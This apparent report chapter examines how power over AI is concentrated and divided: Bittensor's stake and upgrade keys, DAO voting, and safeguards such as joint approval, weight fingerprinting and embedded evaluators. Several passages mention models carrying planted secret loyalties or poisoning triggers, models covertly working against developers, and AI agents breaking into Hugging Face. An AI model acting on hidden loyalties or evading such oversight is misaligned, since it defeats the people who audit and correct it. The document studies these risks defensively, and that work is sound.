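Another measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, squares each holder's share and adds the results. The median subnet scored 0.089, about the same as a subnet divided equally among eleven wallets. Lui and Sun cite an antitrust rule under which a market scoring below 0.15 counts as unconcentrated. That standard is too lenient here, because six of eleven equal validators can outvote the rest, whereas six of eleven equal companies can't normally set the other five's prices.

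### Whether good work pays

Lui and Sun also compared each wallet's rewards with its stake and its performance score. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Role | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | About 0 |

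Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. For validators, this is largely by design, because the formula pays them according to their stake. The link between stake and pay is more surprising for miners, though it may exist partly because successful miners keep their earnings as stake.

The performance scores are also a poor measure of quality because they measure agreement. A miner's score reflects how far validators agree about its work, and a validator's score reflects how close its judgements are to the median. The weak correlations therefore show that rewards did not closely follow the network's own ratings, but they do not show how well rewards followed the quality of the AI work.

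### A cap on stake

Lui and Sun propose making a majority harder to assemble by capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the stake of the wallet at the 88th percentile. In a subnet with 100 wallets, each of the twelve largest would count for no more than the thirteenth. When they applied this cap to the historical data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1% or 2% to about 20%. Milder rules, such as counting only the square root of each stake, made a majority two to three times harder to form.

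As with quadratic voting, a rich holder could get around the cap by dividing tokens among several wallets, although this would be harder because each extra wallet would need one of the subnet's limited places. Lui and Sun also simulated a bonus of up to 20% for wallets with high performance scores, which raised the correlation between miners' performance and rewards by less than 0.01.

The figures understate the true concentration if one person owns many wallets. A validator's wallet can also hold stake from many backers, who share in the earnings but leave the scoring to the validator. The figures are therefore better evidence of who controls the scores than of who owns the tokens. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with the leading network, but others can check their figures against the same public records.

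### What the 2025 redesign changed

The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. Since the change, every subnet has had its own token, which people buy with Bittensor's main token, TAO. At first, subnets with higher-priced tokens received more new TAO. From November 2025, the amount depended on how much TAO investors moved into the subnet, minus what they took out.

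The redesign moved a powerful decision from a committee to anyone with money to invest. Wealthier investors still have more influence because they move more tokens. Maymin followed 128 subnets for 13 months after the change and describes a feedback loop in which subnets that attract capital receive more new tokens, which can attract more capital. Maymin co-owns a project on Bittensor, and the study examined investment returns, not how many wallets could form a majority.

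No published study appears to have repeated Lui and Sun's wallet count since the redesign. Bittensor's *Releases*, a log of its software upgrades, records that in July 2026 nearly half of all TAO was staked on the root network, the part of Bittensor above the subnets. That figure doesn't show how many people controlled the staked TAO.

### Why Covenant AI left Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people, known as the Triumvirate, approve Bittensor's upgrades. Dare alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and changed the network whenever he wanted.

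Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by cutting off new tokens to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, retiring its subnet infrastructure, and selling large amounts of tokens during disagreements to pressure the company.

Steeves answered these four accusations the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions". He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled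 the Triumvirate.

Both accounts may be partly right about the flow of new tokens. Under the rules at the time, selling a subnet's token reduced the new TAO that subnet received, so Steeves could cut Covenant AI's income without any special power. As Steeves pointed out, any holder could do the same. But a small holder's sale would have had little effect, and a co-founder's sales can also lead others to sell.

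TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Some users criticised Covenant AI for not warning investors in its subnets before it left. Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth some $10.2 million, when leaving, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services.

### What the records show about upgrades

On the same day, a new website called Tao Papers published internal documents and an analysis of blockchain records, which it attributed to several whistleblowers. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the site counted 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 and claimed that 38 of them were proposed, first signed and released from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. The other two key holders reportedly signed within minutes, without public discussion.

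A blockchain records which keys signed an upgrade and when, so others can check the count and the timing. It doesn't record who was using a key or what the signers said to each other beforehand. Signing within minutes could mean that the other two approved whatever Steeves sent, or that they had already reviewed the change in private. No one has published an independent check of the 38 upgrades, and the link to Steeves depends on the site's identification of the infrastructure.

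Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that any two of the three key holders can upgrade or pause the whole blockchain without a vote by token holders. The key holders are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. Steeves ran that foundation until February 2026, then became a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which operates the computers that add new records to the blockchain. Two unnamed employees can therefore change the rules for everyone on Bittensor, whether or not Steeves directs them.

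Before the dispute, a February 2026 version of Bittensor's developer documentation already called the Triumvirate a "centralized model" that was useful at the start but has to be replaced. Work on a replacement had also begun by then, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, so Covenant AI's departure can't have prompted it.

### What changed afterwards

Within hours of the announcement, Steeves promised "lock-based subnet ownership", which lets someone take over a subnet from its owner by locking up enough of its tokens for long enough. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a roadmap that set the threshold at 10% in subnets more than a year old, and the key holders still had to switch takeovers on. Bittensor released the ownership rules in July 2026 and in August raised the threshold to 18%, which one participant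 has to reach alone.

This makes it easier to replace an owner who leaves, as Dare did, but it also lets a rich outsider take over a subnet whose owner is doing good work. It does not address Dare's main complaint, which was about the power to upgrade the network.

The same roadmap included a new system for approving upgrades, due that summer. According to Bittensor's log, the system was still not in place in October. Bittensor's documentation shows that the older "senate" vote, in which the largest stakeholders took part, no longer exists. In June, Steeves set a new target of full decentralisation by about December 2027.

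Even under the planned system, only a selected group of up to 20 people could propose changes. The 16 largest eligible stakeholders and the owners of the 16 subnets with the highest token prices would review approved proposals and could cancel them. These 32 reviewers would be chosen again every 60 days. Bittensor warns that until their seats are filled, the review would add no check on the Triumvirate.

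### Who votes where tokens do carry votes

Blockchain projects that let token holders vote often call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 36 of them, holders have to register before they can vote, and on average they had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

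Apathy is only part of the explanation. Many people keep their tokens on an exchange or lend them out to earn interest, and in 14 of the DAOs, more tokens were held in these ways than were registered to vote. If exchanges voted with their customers' tokens, power could become even more concentrated. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in the Uniswap DAO in 2022, but a public outcry made it withdraw.

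Rules meant to protect votes can also concentrate voting power. Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, so that nobody can buy a majority for one vote and sell it afterwards. In Curve, a trading service, people who lock their tokens for four years get the most voting power and the largest share of the profits. Many owners instead give their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the profits and gives the owners a substitute token that they can sell. Convex keeps the votes and now has 53% of the voting power in Curve. In two other DAOs, intermediaries have 57% and 65% of the voting power.

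Dropping the lock would bring back the danger of attackers buying votes. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in ten of which the attackers bought enough votes to take the treasury. They found no such attack on any DAO that requires locking. They suggest letting exchanges pass votes on to their customers, as stockbrokers can do for shareholders. This would allow more people to vote, but wouldn't necessarily raise turnout.

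Older data on Uniswap show equally concentrated control. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that the largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average between 2020 and 2022, though concentration was slowly falling. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that between one and eight addresses could control a third to a half of the tokens in Uniswap and ENS, a naming service. That finding may overstate the concentration, since Pahari and colleagues attribute 37% of Uniswap's tokens to its treasury, which is not supposed to vote.

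*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) examines how much the method of counting holders affects measures of token concentration. Depending on which addresses the researchers included and whether they grouped those with the same owner, ownership of Uniswap's token looked as concentrated as if it were split equally among 92 holders or among only four. All these choices were defensible. Any concentration figure for a token, including Bittensor's, therefore needs a description of how the researchers counted holders. Liu and colleagues also found that two addresses together had enough votes to meet Uniswap's quorum, the minimum support a proposal needs.

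The small groups that control votes are not always made up of project staff. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which project insiders had enough votes to decide alone in only 7.5% of DAOs on average. In the rest, they needed outside support, although with low turnout the support of a few large investors might be enough. If a DAO of this kind voted on how a model should discuss a wealth tax, ten token holders could often decide the result.

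### Tokens added to ordinary services

Some critics doubt that AI tokens decentralise much. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a review of leading projects, argues that many copy the structure of a centralised AI service and add token payments and votes. Of the ten projects in the review's main comparison, only Cortex runs its AI models on the blockchain itself. The others do all or most of their computing elsewhere and use the blockchain mainly for payments, records and voting.

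Control of a blockchain-based AI network depends on who owns the machines and who can change the service. Running a large model on the blockchain itself would be impractically expensive, so computing elsewhere is not proof of central control. Render, for example, sends jobs to graphics chips owned by many different operators. In SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, token holders vote but a foundation leads the strategy. Mafrur also describes Bittensor's token holders as making decisions collectively, but this was no longer true by 2026.

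A rising token price does not show that people are using a decentralised service. Mafrur cites research showing that some AI tokens gained more than 41% in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a centralised product unconnected to them.

### Growth, public records and the right to leave

Some evidence supports the defence that young networks start out concentrated and spread out as they grow. Lui and Sun found lower concentration in subnets with more wallets (a correlation of −0.67) and in older ones (−0.59). But the improvement levelled off after about six months, at an index of 0.08, equivalent to twelve or thirteen equal holders. In some of the largest subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could still form a majority. Growth can help spread stake within a subnet, but it doesn't affect who holds the three keys.

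The public records are a clearer advantage. Outsiders could count Bittensor's wallets and examine the signatures on its upgrades without permission, whereas nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can trace in this way who approved a change to a model's post-training. Knowing that two keys are enough to change Bittensor doesn't give token holders a way to prevent a change, but it lets people decide whether to stay.

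Leaving is also easier than it would be for a dissatisfied team at an AI company. Bittensor's code is under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and change it, and Covenant AI had already published its model's weights. Dare said the company would continue its decentralised training elsewhere. But it couldn't take along Bittensor's community of participants and investors, or a share of the network's new tokens, which Maymin valued in March 2026 at about $1.2 million a day in total. A new network with the same code would have to find its own way to pay people for their computing power.

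## How can power over a centrally run model be divided?

Two key holders are enough to change Bittensor's rules for everyone. A company with an ordinary hierarchy could spread power further by making important decisions about its model depend on several people, some of them outside the company. Under all seven safeguards in the table, one organisation still runs the model.

| Safeguard | Abuse it can stop | Who has to cooperate | In use by late 2026? | How it fails |
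|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval of changes | One person altering or copying the model | Managers and independent signers | At Anthropic, for access to weights | The signers obey the same leader |
| Published specification and prompts | Undeclared instructions | The developer | In part | The published text is late or incomplete |
| Proof of which model is running | Swapping in another model | The developer and whoever checks | As a prototype inside Anthropic | The approved model was already biased |
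| Outside audits | Hidden loyalties and false safety claims | The developer, which grants access | Starting at OpenAI | The developer limits what auditors see |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Abuse that staff know about | Employers and courts | In part | Staff still fear dismissal |
| Sharing the strongest models | Exclusive use by a few leaders | Developers and governments | For some testing and cyber defence | A recipient misuses the model |
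| Buying from several suppliers | Dependence on one compromised model | Government buyers | In the United States | The suppliers share a flaw or a master |

### Joint approval and its arithmetic

Financial firms have a "maker-checker" rule, under which one employee proposes a change and another must approve it. *Risk of AI Abuse by Corporate Insiders Presents Challenges for Compliance Departments* (2024), a note by the law firm Debevoise, suggests the same rule for changes to AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a version for AI developers in which nobody has permanent access to critical machines. An employee who needs access asks a colleague and gives a business reason, and the access lasts for a limited time.

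Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to its model weights since May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, this is one of more than 100 security measures, which mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers from outside the company. The company said it still had to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

A rule about access to weights does not cover everything a single employee could change. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends joint approval for deploying a new model, editing training data and updating the filters that clean the data. System prompts need joint approval at least as much, because one person can change them in minutes. xAI already had a review process in May 2025 when somebody bypassed it to change Grok's prompt. Such a rule would be more reliable if the servers enforced it by refusing to load a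 prompt without enough valid signatures.

Suppose five officers can sign off on changes to a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to abuse power. If a change needs three signatures, the rule fails when at least three of the five are willing. The probability of exactly k willing officers is C(5,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(5−k), where C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose k officers from five. Adding the probabilities for three, four and five gives about 0.12%, or one in 860. If one officer could approve changes alone, the probability of failure would be 5%.

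The number of signatures also affects how often officers block a good change. The last column assumes that each officer refuses a good change 5% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Enough officers would abuse power | Officers block a good change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.001% | 22.6% |

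The first row is the unilateralist's curse again, this time in a company where any of five engineers can edit the system prompt alone.

These figures hold only if the officers decide independently. If all five owe their jobs to the chief executive and will sign whatever they are told to, the rule fails whenever the chief executive abuses power. If the chance of that is 5%, the three-signature rule is no better than a single officer. If the chief executive controls only two of the five and the other three are independent, the rule fails about 0.7% of the time, because the chief executive still needs one of those three to agree. With control of a third officer, the figure returns to 5%. Adding officers therefore helps little if the same person appoints most of them.

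Leaders can also get around a rule without persuading the signers. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives often have the authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. Forethought therefore wants controls that even the most senior staff can't bypass, and different human teams in charge of different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.

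Any retraining could produce a version of a model without safeguards, but researchers retrain models constantly, so requiring three signatures every time would bring much of their work to a halt. Forethought suggests requiring more signatures as a project uses more computing power. Small experiments could then go ahead freely, though somebody would still need to review their records.

### Published rules, and proof of what is running

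Joint approval restrains people inside the company. Publishing the model specification and system prompts lets outsiders object as well, provided the published text is complete. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values that was not in its system prompt. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic soon confirmed that it had used the document in training, and published the full constitution in January 2026. The constitution was more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt, so people who had read only the prompt had missed most of what Anthropic had written to guide the model.

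Anthropic now promises to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, so people may use a model for up to three months before they can read its rules. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company may also train on unpublished guidelines, as long as they fit the constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* likewise acknowledges that the public version may omit details and that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow it.

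Someone also has to compare the published rules with the actual training. Anthropic began checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the constitution, but by October 2026 it had stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That is mildly reassuring, but the checks were meant to find serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, and a Claude model with a hidden bias might overlook the training examples that caused it.

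A separate problem is showing that the approved model is the one that answers. Forethought recommends calculating a digital fingerprint from the weights straight after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking that it still matches the weights. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began to sign all the text fragments that pass through its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare, harmless error. Anthropic designed the project to catch attackers who tamper with its models. The same technique could restrain Anthropic's own leaders only if an outside party held the approved fingerprint and ran the check.

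As with the blockchain checks, a match can't rule out bias in the approved weights. Checking during training is much harder because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights keep changing, so there is nothing fixed to compare them with. Saving a copy after every step would let auditors retrace the training, but a model with a trillion one-byte weights and 100,000 training steps would need 100,000 terabytes of storage for the weights alone.

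### Auditors inside the company

Auditors need more than chat access to a model to find a hidden goal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Only auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in Lamerton and Roger's experiment with planted loyalties, questioning the model directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

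Companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access to their models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, test their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

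More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they publish, to have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and to be paid regardless of their findings. They also want several evaluation organisations working in each company, free to disagree in public.

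On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards successful behaviour.
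- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the calculations inside models while they are training.

Apollo's task might not cover a secret loyalty to OpenAI's leaders, because a model that secretly served the chief executive would be doing what one of its developers intended. The evaluators would have to decide whose intentions count.

OpenAI has also kept much control over the process. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four groups credible and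 their investigations valuable, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

Time is another limit. The outside researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Even a thorough test may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings, as Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company can also read a good report and do nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

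An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it was auditing, and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that evaluators may own shares in an AI company or hope to work there.

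Government evaluators do not need a developer's money, and they can be very good at finding weaknesses. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped OpenAI test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the center found two weaknesses and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Both sides wanted to find those faults, but the Foundation for American Innovation objects that officials have no such incentive to check whether a model is loyal to the president they work for. The executive branch also grants the export licences, contracts and security approvals that developers depend on, so a company may try to please it without being ordered to. The foundation wants Congress to create its own evaluator, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office,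 which already audits federal agencies for Congress. This would help less when the president's party controls Congress and doesn't want such loyalty exposed.

### Staff who report abuse

Auditors often learn where to look from employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, that fear would make staff interviews less useful to auditors, especially if the company chooses the interviewees.

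Companies can write their own protections for staff who report safety problems. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and added a way to make informal enquiries, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. But a leader who wants to abuse power could ignore or repeal a company policy, so legal protection matters. California passed a law in 2025 that forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

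Such laws protect people, but fewer people will be in a position to notice abuse as AI takes over more of the work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Forethought goes further and suggests that AI systems should alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. Both ideas work only if the suspect can't retrain the monitoring model and someone outside the suspect's control receives the alert.

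### Sharing models and buying from several suppliers

A leader with exclusive use of the strongest model could out-plan everyone else, even if the model had no hidden loyalty. Forethought proposes giving trusted outsiders the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. The proposal would make a model's skill at political strategy widely available, including to all the main parties, but give hacking skills first to those who secure critical systems. Military research would stay restricted and be overseen by several government bodies.

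The company could cut off outsiders' access, a risk also faced by members of a joint laboratory who have access to a model but not its weights. Equal access may also mean little if the company can run a million copies and a parliamentary committee can afford only ten. Existing examples of outside access are modest. American government testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly use Anthropic's Mythos. Where sharing a model would be too dangerous, Forethought proposes at least giving several trusted parties the records of how leaders use it.

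Governments can also avoid depending on a single model. The US government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and that year the Pentagon made deals worth up to $200 million each with four developers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that officials could use one developer's model to check another's work. If a secretly biased model left the main argument for a wealth tax out of a briefing, a second model might add it.

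This works only if the models' faults differ. Four makers of military drones would offer little protection if they all used the same AI to design or pilot their machines. Developers also train on many of the same web pages. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which just 250 malicious documents planted a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. One attacker who posted such texts online might therefore affect several suppliers at once. The buyer can also drop suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic.

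### Asking the public

All these safeguards divide power among experts and officials. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, had about 1,000 ordinary Americans propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals online. The researchers turned the widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a small Claude model on it.

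About half of this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. A model trained on it did about as well in tests of knowledge and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias. Anthropic's team decided which proposals to exclude and how to merge the rest. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, though it later took a principle on disability rights from it.

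OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a similar number of people, but from 19 countries. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests on which people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not write rules or read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

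A researcher and an AI system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, taking into account safety policy and products already in development. Proposals that affected the Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also acknowledges that participants had to be able to read English, that its choice of requests shaped the feedback, and that the heavy use of automation may make the process seem less legitimate.

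Both experiments produced changes, and OpenAI published its data so that others could examine the participants' views. But the participants were only advisers, so OpenAI could still have refused if most of them had wanted ChatGPT to give equal space to both sides of the wealth-tax debate. A public panel would share power only if the company could not change the specification without the panel's consent.

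### The case for existing institutions

*When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches technologists, argues against building any new participatory bodies. It criticises the proposal, popular among some activist groups, to move authority over AI to the communities that AI affects. The essay objects that nobody has explained which communities count or how to weigh one against another, and that the people who attend public consultations tend to be activists, academics and professionals. Recruiting a broad sample, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, partly answers the last objection but not the first two.

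The essay's alternative draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules, lived with the consequences, and learned from using it whether the rules worked. Several forms of monitoring also overlapped, so one failure did not bring down the system. Farmers in eastern Spain, for example, share out water within each canal themselves, while a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between canals.

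Applied to AI, this would mean cancer doctors set the standards for AI in cancer care, because they discover its faults as they work. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could buy a different tool. None of them would need a new law to do so. A developer would have to satisfy many institutions, which is harder than winning over one regulator. Courts already play a similar part. For example, Judge Lin ruled against the government's wider boycott of Anthropic.

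But professions have their own interests. A reader commenting on the essay points out that taxi drivers, asked as experts, might call a driverless car unsafe when their real objection is that it will take their jobs. Many uses of AI fall outside any profession. Doctors can reject a biased diagnostic tool, but no licensing body oversees someone at home asking a chatbot about a wealth tax.

The essay concedes that such institutions, however many there are, cannot undo the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. It leaves the security of model weights and limits on dangerous capabilities to states, acting alone or together. A hospital that rejects a model can protect its own patients, but it has no say in how the developer trains the next one or what the developer's leaders do with models they never sell.
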